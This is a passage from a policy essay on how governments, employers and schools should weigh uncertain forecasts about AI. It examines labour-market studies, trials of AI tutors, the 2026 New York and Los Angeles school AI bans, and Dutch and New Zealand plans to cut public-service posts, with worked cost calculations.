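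Studies of graduates seem to disagree. Fairlie and Wu used the government's household survey for June to August 2026, when new graduates are looking for work, and found no jump in unemployment among them compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but didn't change the conclusion. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, found that graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower.

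Both can be right, because Fairlie and Wu looked mainly at graduates as a whole, which dilutes an effect on a few subjects, and because someone who studied computing and now works in a shop does not count as unemployed. The Census paper attributes part of the lower earnings to moves into lower-paying sectors. Workers' prospects can therefore worsen a good deal before unemployment rises, which makes it a poor early warning.

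Studies of whole economies find less effect on employment. The Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). In France, companies have hired fewer young people on permanent contracts in exposed occupations since the end of 2022, but total employment does not differ significantly between companies that use AI heavily and others (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*). Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, found slower wage growth in exposed occupations and no effect on employment, the reverse of what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found for young workers. Edlich and Slok work for the investment firm Apollo, and their data end in 2025.

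According to the newest American figures, reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. White-collar employment is now 1.5 million below its 2005 to 2019 trend. The researchers who calculated this gap think interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it.

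### Call centres, retraining and immigration

Call-centre work is the clearest case of an occupation that AI firms said they would replace. Sam Altman of OpenAI forecast that customer-support jobs would be "totally gone". According to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, worldwide headcount was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It had fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without a year-on-year fall. The decline began in rich countries and is getting steeper.

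The timing is consistent with an effect from AI chatbots, and call centres in middle-income countries have fallen behind other office work that they used to track. But 5.3% in under three years is far from "totally gone", and the Philippine industry association says its firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025. AI may even help offshore centres. One economist told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when software translates for them. That would move jobs between countries, so a rich country's job losses could overstate how many jobs AI has replaced.

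Where departing workers go next matters for retraining. Of those in middle-income countries who changed jobs, only 10.8% moved into better-paid work in technical support, customer success or software and data. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. A scheme like Kendall's, which teaches people to use AI, suits workers whose jobs survive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found flat or rising employment where AI helps people with their work. But someone whose job has disappeared needs training for a different occupation, and the government offering it has to know which occupations will be hiring.

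Karp's argument about immigration fails on fit, because the jobs AI is most likely to affect soon are in offices, while many migrants build houses, harvest crops or care for old people. Even if AI shrinks office work, an ageing country may need just as many care workers. The forecast could at most justify fewer visas for junior programmers. Governments can also change visa numbers every year, so they have little reason to act before they see AI's effects on jobs.

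### "Stop hiring juniors now" and "build income support now"

Both arguments start from Amodei's forecast and become stronger if time horizons keep doubling every few months, but their other premises must establish different things.

| Premise | "Stop hiring juniors now" | "Build income support now" |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI does much routine junior work already, but is weaker on judgment | AI would have to do many people's jobs, and the jobs they would move to |
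| Adoption | One company, which can check its own systems | Employers across the economy, within a few years |
| Result | Lower wage costs now, fewer experienced staff later | Lasting unemployment, which no national figures show yet |
| Fit | Giving juniors different work may be better | Schemes for laid-off workers miss people whom nobody hired |
| Timing | The company can decide again every year | A payment system takes years to build, but payments can start later |

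Income support looks weaker on capability, adoption and result. It can still be the better decision, because being wrong about it costs much less.

Suppose a company normally hires 20 graduates a year, each of whom costs €25,000 more to train than their work brings in. Freezing graduate hiring for two years saves €1 million on 40 graduates. If AI can do the work of experienced staff by the time those graduates would have become experienced, the company keeps the €1 million. If it can't, the company has to replace the 24 who would have stayed by hiring from competitors at an extra €100,000 each. That costs €2.4 million, for a net loss of €1.4 million. The freeze therefore saves money on average only if the probability that AI will be able to do the work by then is above 1.4 ÷ (1.0 + 1.4), or about 58%.

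Suppose a government could spend €300 million on a system that would pay a million newly unemployed people within two weeks instead of three months. If mass job losses come and the system isn't there, the delay costs each of them €3,000 in debts and lost homes, or €3 billion in total. The break-even probability is €300 million ÷ €3 billion, or 10%.

Suppose the company and the government agree that there is a 30% chance of AI doing most junior office work by 2031. The company should keep hiring, because the chance that AI will do experienced people's work as well is even lower. For the government's case to hold, the people replaced must also be unable to find other jobs. If it puts the chance of that at 50%, the combined chance is 15%, which is enough to justify the system. These figures are invented, but managers and officials could estimate most of them for themselves.

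A company can reasonably reply that if it can attract experienced people for an extra €40,000 each, replacing the missing 24 costs €960,000, less than it saved, so the freeze pays even if AI falls short. But this works only while other companies keep training people. If they all freeze hiring, there will be nobody to attract, and young people will have lost their way into the occupation. An industry can share the cost of training, as large employers in Britain have had to do since 2017 through a payroll levy. A company can also change the entry-level job. In February 2026 IBM, which had slowed back-office hiring in 2023, said it would triple its US entry-level hiring that year, with junior programmers doing less routine coding and spending more time with customers.

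The case for income support is also weaker if it means paying everyone now. Yang's $1,000 a month for some 240 million adult citizens would cost about $2.9 trillion a year. Most of that is a transfer rather than a loss, but taxpayers must fund it, and recipients may work a little less. In an American trial that gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group. If AI does not cause mass unemployment, a country would have raised those taxes to address a problem that never arose. It may still want a basic income for other reasons, such as reducing poverty.

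A payment system would be useful even without AI. In 2020 American states' old unemployment systems couldn't calculate a percentage of each person's lost wages, so Congress added a flat $600 a week for everyone, which gave many people more than they had earned. Berger expects recessions to keep driving unemployment, so what matters to the government is the chance of either a recession or mass replacement by AI, which is well above 15%.

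The design of the support matters more than usual because employers are mostly hiring fewer people rather than dismissing more. Obama's wage insurance would have required at least three years with the last employer, which excludes graduates who never got a first job. Irwin and Brown describe an alternative proposed by Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services instead of relying on cash payments. That would reach people without a work history, but a government would have to find the money before the gains arrive or wait until they do.

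A government that builds the system still needs a trigger for using it. It could start payments to young jobseekers when unemployment among people aged 22 to 25 has been at least two percentage points above its average for the same months of the previous three years, for six months in a row. The comparison has to use the same months because Fairlie and Wu found that recent graduates' unemployment is nearly two points higher in summer than in the rest of the year. A trigger that ignored the season could start the payments every June.

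## Apply the test to schools and universities

Universities faced an earlier version of this argument in 2012, when companies began promoting massive open online courses, or MOOCs, which teach very large numbers of students through video and automatic marking. Sebastian Thrun, a co-founder of the course company Udacity, told *Wired* that in fifty years only ten institutions in the world would deliver higher education.

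### Online courses in 2012 and 2013

In June 2012 Helen Dragas and Mark Kington, who led the University of Virginia's governing board, asked the university's president, Teresa Sullivan, to resign. Eight days earlier, Dragas had emailed Kington an article about a "coming revolution" in higher education, according to The Nation's *Sullivan Resignation Spotlights Debate About Online Education*. *College and University Governance* (2013), an investigation by the American Association of University Professors, quotes a business-school trustee who supported them as writing that the university was not "sufficiently tuned" to changes in funding, the internet and technology. After two weeks of protest, the board voted unanimously to keep Sullivan.

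Dragas cited state funding, pay and retirements as well as online courses, and the professors' association concluded that she had never fully explained herself. The university joined Coursera, a competitor of Udacity, the following month while Sullivan was still in charge, so it did not need a new president to act on the forecast.

In January 2013, San José State University in California began a trial of three entry-level courses with Udacity, at $150 each, for just under 300 students. Firmin, Schiorring and colleagues (2013), in *SJSU+ Augmented Online Learning Environment Pilot Project*, found that only a third of the 213 students they analysed had passed.

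| Course | San José State's own students who passed | Other students who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Remedial algebra | 29.8% | 17.6% |
| College algebra | 50.0% | 11.9% |
| Statistics | 54.3% | 48.7% |

The project had sought out people who were likely to struggle, including students who had failed remedial algebra and 60 pupils from a high school in a poor area. Among students who handed in at least the median number of problem sets, 56% passed, compared with 10% of the rest. Firmin and colleagues considered effort the best predictor of success, though some students may have stopped handing in work because they already couldn't follow the material.

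The university paused the courses in July. The summer results, published soon afterwards, looked much better. The pass rate in college algebra rose from about 25% to 73%, and more than two-thirds of the 1,380 students who completed a course passed (The Cite's *SJSU Online Pilot Posts Better Results* (2013)). But 2,091 students had enrolled, according to San José State University's *SJSU Plus* (2013), so probably fewer than half of those who started passed. The summer students were also different. e-Literate, a blog about education technology, pointed out that only 15% were at high school and another 12% had only a high-school diploma.

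*An Examination of the Outcomes of a Brief and Innovative Partnership* later compared three versions of the statistics and psychology courses. Students in the first Udacity courses did worse than those in classrooms, but students in online courses that the university had redesigned passed at rates similar to those in classrooms. Online teaching could therefore work, but the first cheap version had not worked for the students it was meant to help.

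In November 2013 Thrun told *Fast Company* that Udacity had "a lousy product", and he turned the company towards job training. Online study kept growing, and by autumn 2022 more than half of American college students were taking at least one online course through their own colleges. The technology spread as the enthusiasts of 2012 had predicted, but it did not replace universities as they had expected.

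### What people now want schools to do

The present version centres on AI tutors. Korchevskyi (2026), in *Every child will get AI. Not every child will get a teacher*, expects every child to have an AI tutor soon, but not necessarily a human one. In 2023 the computer scientist Stuart Russell told the *Guardian* that such tutors could lead schools to employ fewer teachers, possibly none. At Alpha School, a private chain that began in Texas, children already learn their core subjects from software for about two hours a day, with adults as "guides".

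Some governments are buying access. Estonia began giving 20,000 upper-secondary students AI tools in 2025, and in December that year El Salvador announced that it would provide xAI's chatbot, Grok, to more than a million pupils over two years. Others have made lessons about AI compulsory. Beijing has required at least eight hours a year since September 2025. These decisions rely on different premises:

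| Decision | Expectation behind it | What most needs evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Larger classes or fewer teachers | AI will tutor every pupil | Result: pupils learn as much with fewer adults |
| Buying every pupil access | Pupils who use AI early will get ahead | Result: having AI leads to learning |
| Compulsory lessons about AI | Most jobs will involve AI | Timing: what a pupil learns at 12 still applies at 20 |
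| Dropping coding | AI will write the programs | Fit: getting a job is the only reason to learn it |
| Banning AI for younger children | AI will weaken their thinking | Result: school use causes harm at those ages |

### What the trials found

In November 2026 Walker, Fesler and colleagues published an updated Stanford University review of research on generative AI in education. The table shows six trials from the review. In each, researchers randomly assigned pupils, teachers or tutors.

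| Trial | Who took part | What they used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, 8 weeks | 1,423 pupils in grades 7–8 | Google's Gemini in half of maths lessons, in pairs, with goals set by teachers | Maths scores 0.258 standard deviations higher |
| Britain, 7 weeks | 165 pupils aged 13–15 | A Google AI tutor, with a human tutor checking every message | At least as good as human tutors, and better on new topics |
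| United States | 6,997 pupils in grades 6–8 | AI hints and explanations on a maths practice platform | Slower practice and no overall gain |
| Türkiye, 4 sessions | About 1,000 high-school students | An ordinary GPT-4 chatbot for maths practice | Exam scores 17% lower without AI |
| United States, 2 months | 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils in poorer schools | AI suggestions to human tutors during sessions | Mastery of topics 4 to 14 percentage points higher |
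| Türkiye, one semester | 193 teachers and 2,816 pupils | A chatbot that helped teachers prepare and assess | Lower motivation, no change in average exam scores |

A gain of 0.258 standard deviations would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. That is a large effect for eight weeks, though stronger pupils gained more than weaker ones. Google's team ran the trial with a partner organisation, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

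The first Turkish trial shows that practice scores are a poor guide to learning. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the comparison group while they had it, then 17% worse in the exam. Another group had a version that gave hints written with teachers' help instead of answers. They did 127% better in practice and about the same as the comparison group in the exam, so the hints prevented the harm but did not improve learning.

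Outside of trials, students seem to use AI in the same way as the group that did worse. Researchers studied 3.2 million answers on an American maths platform before and after ChatGPT's release. Older students began to spend less time on problems they could easily paste into a chatbot. Their odds of answering such problems correctly under supervision fell by about 25% compared with problems that were harder to paste.

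Full answers can help students more than hints do. In a trial with 199 American college students, those who got the answer and an explanation at once later scored higher than those whom the chatbot first encouraged and prompted. Full answers may be less useful to a teenager who wants to finish the homework than to a college student who wants to understand the material.

The trials with tutors and teachers also differ. Tutors in the American trial got a suggestion mid-conversation and had to decide what to do with it. Pupils of the least experienced and lowest-rated tutors gained most, and the tool cost about $20 per tutor a year. The Turkish teachers mostly used the chatbot to produce teaching materials and changed them little. Barshay (2026) reports in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* that scores fell among the pupils of weaker teachers, and that pupils found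 the lessons less interesting and enjoyable.

Most of these trials used older models. A better model will explain fractions to pupils better, but it will also do their homework better, so more capable models alone won't make pupils learn more.

### What the Stanford review could not conclude

The review draws on a collection of 1,686 papers, of which 52 met its standard for showing cause and effect, up from 20 in March 2026. The other papers are not necessarily bad, because many describe how people use AI without trying to measure its effects. Only five of the 32 new studies tested tools for pupils in American schools, and most of the other 27 took place in universities.

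Walker and colleagues found that AI tends to help more when students use it to understand something than when it does the work for them, although neither use helps consistently. They could not say whether gains last, because the longest follow-ups they cite for successful tools came about a week later. They also could not say which students gain most, which features of a tool matter, or whether AI widens the gap between rich and poor.

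None of the 52 studies reduced the number of teachers or enlarged classes. The British trial came closest to replacing a person, but a human tutor approved every message. People who cite this research to argue for fewer teachers are therefore making a claim that nobody has tested.

The same applies to buying access for a whole country. El Salvador plans to introduce its chatbots in schools over two years. It could cheaply measure their effect by choosing at random which schools go first and comparing their exam results with those of the schools still waiting.

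### The bans in New York and Los Angeles

On 2 September 2026 New York City banned pupils up to eighth grade (about age 13) from using generative AI in school for one school year. The ban covers nearly 600,000 children, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Pupils with disabilities and those learning English can get exceptions. Up to 50,000 high-school students can use five approved programs, and all high-school students will take two 45-minute lessons a year about AI. Hours later Los Angeles suspended generative AI on school devices for all 378,000 of its students.

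The bans are based on expected harm, while others justify buying AI by its expected benefits. Mayor Zohran Mamdani rejected the industry's view that AI in early education is inevitable. He also said he had yet to see a study showing that it helps children in elementary or middle school, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit (NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026)).

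Mamdani was nearly right. The trial in Sierra Leone found gains at those ages, but Google took part in it. Two studies of American sixth-graders found higher state test scores among users of the reading program Coursemojo, but neither assigned pupils at random, and an assessor would want to know who paid for them. The large American maths trial, which found no overall gain, supports his claim. But the clearest evidence of harm comes from teenagers, and New York is letting some teenagers use AI while banning it for younger children. Hardly any of the 52 studies looked at children under ten.

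This lack of evidence is a good reason to wait if the city learns something while it waits. New York will pilot AI only in high schools, so next summer it will know little more about younger children than it does now. It could have let randomly chosen sixth-grade classes keep an approved program and compared their exam results with those of other classes. It also has no baseline, because officials have admitted that they have little hard data on how much AI schools were using (Chalkbeat, *NYC’s new school AI ban explained*, 2026).

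In the ban's favour, it lasts one year, and the average child probably loses little if most programs produce no gain. But some children may lose more. New York has switched off the AI in Amira, a program that listens to children read, and Casap argues in *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?* that blanket bans take early reading help away from the children who need it. This is an opinion, not a trial result. Still, a six-year-old who falls behind this year can't get the year back, so the city should review early reading tools first.

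Neither ban covers phones or home computers. In a 2025 survey by the research organisation RAND, 54% of middle and high school students said they used AI for school (*Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*). A school ban might protect time for children to practise without help, but it can't show what happens to their homework.

New York and Los Angeles have changed course on AI in schools before. Both blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 and had begun to lift the blocks by August 2023 (Mills Rodrigo, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, 2026). Los Angeles then launched its own AI platform, Ed, in March 2024 with a promise to revolutionise schooling, and it failed within months. In Chicago, school board candidates are signing a pledge for a three-year moratorium (Axios, *AI backlash comes to the classroom*, 2026). That would need much stronger evidence than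 a one-year ban, because AI will change a great deal in three years and a child who is seven when the moratorium starts will be ten when it ends.

### Dropping coding, and adding lessons about AI

In 2019 Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's head of education, argued that teaching children to program was a waste of time because machines would be as good at it (Hamilton, Wiliam and Hattie, *The Future of AI in Education*, 2023). Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave similar advice in 2024. Schleicher was right about what machines would be able to do.

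The argument is weak on fit. AI also writes essays, translates and proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so the same reasoning would justify removing mathematics and writing from the timetable. Schools teach those subjects partly because pupils need them to learn other things and to judge other people's claims. In a small Canadian trial, beginners who let ChatGPT write a whole program did well on the task but often did not understand the result, so they would have had difficulty noticing a mistake in it.

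Schleicher's advice is stronger for a course that exists only to prepare pupils for programming jobs. An 11-year-old who starts such a course in 2027 will look for work in the mid-2030s, and companies are already hiring fewer junior programmers. A school could reasonably spend less time on the details of a programming language and more on working out what a program should do and testing whether it does, which would be useful whether or not AI writes the code.

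Lessons about AI have a similar problem, because instructions for using today's chatbot will soon be out of date. The skill of checking an answer will stay useful for longer, and a trial with 179 American university students found that those who were better at prompting and verifying AI learned more from it. New York's two lessons take up 90 minutes a year in total, so little time is lost even if the forecast behind them is wrong.

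In August 2023, Hamilton and colleagues recommended planning as if AI that surpasses people at all complex tasks might be only two years away. They meant this as a permanent precaution, so it has no deadline after which it would be wrong. It is a good enough reason for small precautions, such as their proposal to run trials before children get unrestricted access. It doesn't justify closing a subject, because it would have justified closing one in 2023 too.

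### "AI tutors mean we can train fewer teachers"

Suppose an education minister announces that the country will train a quarter fewer secondary teachers from 2027 because AI tutors will make up the difference.

The capability premise has good support if it is about explaining a topic to a willing pupil. The British trial suggests that AI could do this under supervision, and models have improved since. Teachers also keep thirty teenagers working, notice when a child is in trouble at home and decide what the class should do next. The minister must either show that the forecast covers those jobs too or say who will do them.

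Gonzalez, in *What Happens When AI Outruns Title I Schools?*, cites a University of Chicago study that found less use of AI in schools with more disadvantaged pupils. Those schools often have the most trouble recruiting teachers. Fortune (2026) describes a report by a group of experts who fear that these schools will eventually use AI as a substitute for teachers while richer schools keep theirs.

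To assess the result premise, the minister needs to know how much larger classes would lower scores. In a Tennessee experiment in the 1980s, young children in classes of about 15 scored roughly 0.2 standard deviations higher than those in classes of about 22. If the effect is proportional, two extra pupils would lower scores by about 0.06 standard deviations. An AI tutor as good as the one in Sierra Leone would more than make up for that, but one like the American maths tutor would not. However, teachers in Sierra Leone set the goals and led discussions, so the gain might shrink if each teacher had more pupils.

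Even if the tutors work, training fewer teachers may not be the best response. The country could use the tutors and keep its class sizes, giving pupils both benefits, so the minister has to argue that the money would do more good elsewhere. Time saved on preparation doesn't help the case much, since teachers using ChatGPT in a trial in England saved 25 minutes a week, about 1% of their working time.

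Timing is the weakest premise. Suppose the country has 200,000 secondary teachers, a tenth leave each year, and 20,000 new ones replace them. If it trains only 15,000 a year for four years, it will have about 183,000 teachers, and the average class will grow from 25 pupils to 27. If the minister then finds that the AI tutors don't work and trains 22,000 teachers a year, it will take another six years to get back to 200,000. Classes will be too large for about ten years, and some children will spend all of secondary school in them.

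A supporter can fairly answer that pupils are going without help now. Goodnight's *Can High-Impact Tutoring Survive Post-Pandemic Funding Loss?* reports that American schools used federal pandemic money to expand tutoring, and that some districts have cut or paused it since the money ran out. Others may keep only a weaker version. David Blazar, who studied all 24 of Maryland's school districts, expects larger groups and fewer sessions, and districts told him that finding tutors was a major obstacle (EdSurge's *What Happens to High-Impact Tutoring When the Pandemic Money Is Gone?*). Some countries also can't find enough teachers, and a pupil with no maths teacher may have no alternative to an AI tutor.

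This is a strong reason to give those pupils AI tutors soon, but not to train fewer teachers. A school can stop using a tutor at the end of a term if exam results are poor, but the country would need years to make up a shortage of teachers.

The minister could start in September 2027 with 300 schools, divided at random into three groups. The first would carry on as before, the second would get AI tutors and keep its class sizes, and the third would get AI tutors and classes of 27. The government would cut training places only if, after two years, pupils in the third group did at least as well as those in the first in exams taken without AI. If pupils in the second group did better still, the minister would also know how much learning the country would give up to save on teachers' salaries.

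## Apply the test to government staffing and health services

The minister who wants to train fewer teachers is hypothetical, but several governments have made similar decisions about their own staff. The Netherlands and New Zealand have announced how many posts they will cut and by when, and both expect AI to do some of the work. England plans to employ fewer health workers in 2035 than it once expected to need. Canada is cutting posts while it spends more on AI, and France and Australia have promised that AI will not replace their public servants.

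### Which parts of the Dutch plan rely on AI

On 26 October 2026 Eric van der Burg sent parliament *Voortgangsbrief Slagvaardige Overheid* (2026), the letter behind the Dutch plan to cut 25,000 posts. In it the cabinet promised to make government simpler, smarter and smaller, and to produce a multi-year plan within six months. Stan reported that the details of the cuts will come in the spring budget update, a few months after the AI goals.

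Monterie (2026) reports in *Kabinet rekent op ai voor forse bezuiniging op personeel* that the cabinet mainly wants AI to take over administrative work and answer the public's questions at any hour. Most of the other measures do not involve AI.

| Measure | Does it need AI? |
|---|---|
| Chatbots for the public, and software for administrative tasks | Yes |
| Fewer people checking tax returns | Partly, since ordinary software can check some returns |
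| Joint purchasing and standard IT systems | Mostly no, though AI would be easier to install afterwards |
| At least 500 rules a year scrapped or simplified | No |
| Fewer advisory councils (now 28), advisory committees (about 150) and policy evaluations (about 400 a year) | No |
| One desk for every two employees, and the sale of surplus buildings | No |
| Some tasks reduced or dropped | No |

The plan could succeed even if the AI forecast is wrong, because Van der Burg expects the largest gain from simpler policy. But the cabinet has not said how many posts any of these measures would account for, so nobody can say how much of the plan would still work.

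Parliament has passed non-binding motions asking the cabinet to raise government productivity by 20% through AI. With that gain, about 133,000 people could do the work of 160,000, which would allow about 26,700 posts to be cut, slightly more than the whole plan requires. The assistants in the British and French trials saved about 6% of working time. If all of that time could be turned into job cuts, about 9,600 of the 160,000 posts could go, less than two-fifths of the target. Newer systems should save more time than those assistants did, but some saved time won't allow posts to be cut. Until the cabinet publishes its own estimate, MPs have good reason to ask why AI should allow cuts of much more than 10,000 posts.

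AI can contribute very little to the savings in 2027, the first year. Dividing €3.5 billion by 25,000 posts gives €140,000 a post, so saving €900 million in 2027 would take about 6,400 posts left empty for the whole year. The cabinet won't have set its goals for AI until that year has begun. That year's savings will have to come from vacancies, outside contractors, buildings or work that the government stops doing.

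Cutting 25,000 posts over nine years means losing about 2,800 a year, which is less than 2% of the workforce and fewer than the number of officials who retire or resign in an ordinary year. But the cuts would be uneven, and some departments could lose 45% or even 60% of their staff. In a department that lost 60%, each remaining official would have to do two and a half times as much to keep up the same work. No trial of office AI has produced a gain of that size, so these departments will mostly have to drop tasks. Van der Burg wrote to parliament that government would have to choose what to do less of "or not at all" (Darroch, 2026, *Van der Burg plans to use more AI so government can cut payroll*).

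Darroch also reported that the tax office and the employment benefits agency UWV are unlikely to be spared, although both are already under strain. Van der Burg's own example of what AI can do is check tax returns. But the tax office has wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm, and the government has spent years and billions of euros compensating them. Today's AI is far better than that algorithm, but the affair shows how many officials a government may need to correct the mistakes of a system meant to save work.

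### Earlier Dutch cabinets promised cuts too

Every Dutch cabinet since that of Ruud Lubbers, who became prime minister in 1982, has wanted a smaller civil service, according to EenVandaag's *Hoe haalbaar is het schrappen van duizenden ambtenaren?* (2026). Central government had between 115,000 and 125,000 full-time staff from 2000 to 2018, and the number then rose to 160,000 by the end of 2025. In a parliamentary question, MPs in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, noted that the government had added 3,934 full-time posts in the first half of 2025, when it was supposed to be making savings.

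This history is a reason to doubt the target. Marieke Blom, chief economist of the bank ING, told The Straits Times that governments had followed earlier cuts with more hiring. The history also shows that the target is less drastic than it sounds. If the cabinet removes all 25,000 posts, central government will still have about 135,000, 19% more than in 2018.

The government of 2018 had fewer tasks, though. Frits van der Meer, an emeritus professor of public administration, told EenVandaag that new rules on climate, defence and security keep adding work, and that officials are still dealing with the childcare scandal and the earthquake damage from gas extraction in Groningen. He said it was the wrong order to start from an amount of money. He would first ask which staff each department has added in the past six years, why, and what they have achieved. He also feared that Van der Burg was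 overestimating AI, because much government work involves dealing directly with people.

EenVandaag supports the case against cuts by comparing the Netherlands, which has 70.9 public employees per thousand inhabitants, with the EU average of 94. But the comparison can't show whether the ministries are too large, because central government employs only about nine of the 70.9. The rest work elsewhere, for instance in municipalities.

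MPs mostly objected to the lack of detail. Dagblad010's *Stevige kritiek vanuit Kamer op plan voor minder ambtenaren* (2026) reports that Mohammed Mohandis of the opposition party PRO compared the letter to an empty shell. André Flach, of the small Christian party SGP, asked Arend Kisteman, from Van der Burg's own party, why this attempt would succeed. Kisteman pointed to the "rock-hard target", and Flach answered that writing down a number achieves nothing by itself.

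Digitalisation has a similar record. As Monterie reported, Van der Burg warned parliament that AI is no miracle cure and that earlier digital projects often led to more staff, extra tasks and higher spending on outside IT workers. Such candour is unusual. *Vertrouw niet blind op de 'grote kansen' van AI* (2026), an essay in Binnenlands Bestuur, a Dutch magazine for public officials, argues that statements about AI tend to begin with its "great opportunities" and then call for investment, without asking how realistic those opportunities are. Van der Burg did raise that question, but he has not yet explained what the government will do differently this time.

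### How New Zealand's target fell from 60,000 to 55,000

New Zealand's government announced in May 2026 that it would cut 8,700 posts from the core public service by mid-2029. The broadcaster RNZ obtained 16 official documents from the lead-up to the decision, which show how the number changed. IT Brief's *How to cut public sector jobs?* (2026) includes RNZ's account of them.

| When | Target | What happened |
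|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 57,400 | Officials discussed it and noted that no cut of this size had happened since the reforms of the early 1990s |
| April 2026 | 60,000 by 2029 | Officials were working towards this figure |
| Three weeks before the May Budget | 55,000 | The minister, Paul Goldsmith, told them to treat it "as a starting point" |
| Within days of the officials' reply | 55,000 or fewer, by 2029 | Sir Brian Roche, the Public Service Commissioner, backed it |
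| May 2026 | 55,000 by mid-2029 | Nicola Willis, the finance minister, announced it |

Officials replied to Goldsmith that the 55,000 target could increase the risks to performance, and advised taking longer, perhaps until 2031. Roche, who runs the commission those officials work for, accepted that the target needed "a higher risk tolerance" but supported the earlier date. He wrote that ministers should treat the cut as a minimum so that the government would capture the full value of AI, and that this is what he would do if it were his own business and money.

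The figure of 55,000 is about 1% of New Zealand's population and matches the size of the public service in 2017. It did not come from an estimate of what AI could do. A country may reasonably decide to limit its spending on administration to that level, but if it relies on AI to make the cuts manageable, someone has to check that AI can do so. RNZ found scores of pages about the choice between 60,000 and 55,000, but little detailed modelling of the savings from AI, its cost or how agencies would introduce it. The government has blanked out most of a 4 May paper on managing the cuts, so some of that modelling may exist. If it does, ministers could strengthen their case by publishing it.

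The cut is also larger than the announcement suggested. At the end of June the public service had 63,912 full-time posts, so reaching 55,000 means losing 8,912. Agencies must also remove posts to make room for about 2,400 new ones created by budget decisions over two years, which puts more than 11,000 existing posts at risk (Tilo, 2026, *NZ public service chiefs told to model 15% staff cuts*, drawing on reporting by the newspaper The Post).

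If the new posts come with new work, about 52,600 New Zealand officials will have to do what 63,912 do now. That takes a productivity gain of about 21%, or nearly 7% a year for three years. If the deadline were 2031, as officials suggested, it would take about 4% a year. The Dutch plan requires a gain of about 18.5% in all, or less than 2% a year until 2035. Dropping tasks would lower all these figures. Roche wanted chief executives to identify programmes to stop, though he admitted that the government had tried this before "with very limited success".

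### What two more years would have cost

Ministers had a reason to reject the 2031 date, because a slower cut saves less. The government expects its overhaul to save NZ$2.4 billion over four years. If those years run from mid-2026 and the 8,700 posts disappear at an even pace until mid-2029, the government avoids paying for 21,750 years of work, saving about NZ$110,000 for each year of work. Spreading the same cut over five years would mean paying for 8,700 more years of work by mid-2031, or about NZ$960 million.

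The officials' advice was therefore worth taking only if the slower cut would avoid more than about NZ$960 million of expected harm. If they thought the fast cut had a 30% chance of causing failures that the slower one would prevent, those failures would have to cost NZ$3.2 billion to justify the delay. Longer queues alone are unlikely to cost that much, but officials had also warned that relying only on a staff cap could lead to "potential regulatory failures". In New Zealand's leaky-homes crisis, houses built mainly in the 1990s and early 2000s let in water and rotted, and a 2009 estimate put the cost at NZ$11.3 billion. Looser building rules and poor inspection caused much of that, not a staff cut, so the crisis shows only how expensive a regulatory failure can be. If the fast cut risked a loss of that size, an 8.5% increase in the chance of it would be enough to justify the delay.

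None of the papers RNZ described includes this comparison of the two dates. The calculation is crude, and it might have supported the ministers' position.

The NZ$110,000 is close to an average public servant's pay, so the NZ$2.4 billion may include little or nothing for the cost of buying and running AI, or for redundancy payments. Cabinet papers also warned that AI might take a long time to produce gains, and that agencies held to a tight cap might hire more contractors and consultants instead. An agency that replaces an employee with a contractor meets the target but may spend more.

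### A smaller digital agency and no settled government

On 1 April 2026 New Zealand created the Government Digital Delivery Agency to lead the public service's use of technology. In May Willis criticised the public service for its "dangerously slow" adoption of digital technology and AI. On 11 November, four days after the general election, the Public Service Commission proposed to shrink the new agency.

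News Wire's *Public Service Commission plans to cut nearly a third of New Zealand...* (2026) takes its figures from a statement by the public-service union. The agency's 158 permanent posts would fall to 113 and its 14 fixed-term posts to one. The union called this a huge loss of experience. But 24 of the permanent posts are vacant, so permanent staff would fall from 134 to 113, about 16%.

The change in the agency's job may have more effect than the change in its size. It would advise other agencies instead of running services itself, and the unit that supports govt.nz, the government's main website, would close. The proposal doesn't make clear who would look after the website. The commission has some grounds for a change, since a review that Roche released in July found that digital spending was fragmented and that the agency had limited influence over funding, design and purchasing. But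 an adviser with no delivery staff could have even less influence, and the government is counting on central control of technology spending to save up to NZ$3.9 billion over five years. The proposal counts against the adoption premise unless other agencies are gaining the engineers that this one would lose.

Ministers may not get to carry out the plan. A week after the election, New Zealand still had a caretaker government, neither bloc could claim a settled majority, and the official result was due on 27 November. Before the vote, the commission had asked department heads to prepare options by mid-November for a 15% cut, so that whichever government took office could weigh the consequences of keeping the target. That is a sensible use of the pause, but the options would be more useful if each department also had to state which work AI would do, by when and at what cost.

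### The case for cutting first

Governments have serious reasons to want fewer officials. As populations age, pensions and health care cost more and there are fewer workers to pay for them. Tony Blair, whose institute estimated that AI could partly automate more than 40% of public-sector tasks, argues that AI can help countries afford these costs. Another reason, van der Burg told van Trigt, is that government is the largest competitor for workers whom other employers need. If van der Burg is right, cutting a post that AI makes unnecessary does more than save a salary, because a hospital or a builder may be able to hire the person.

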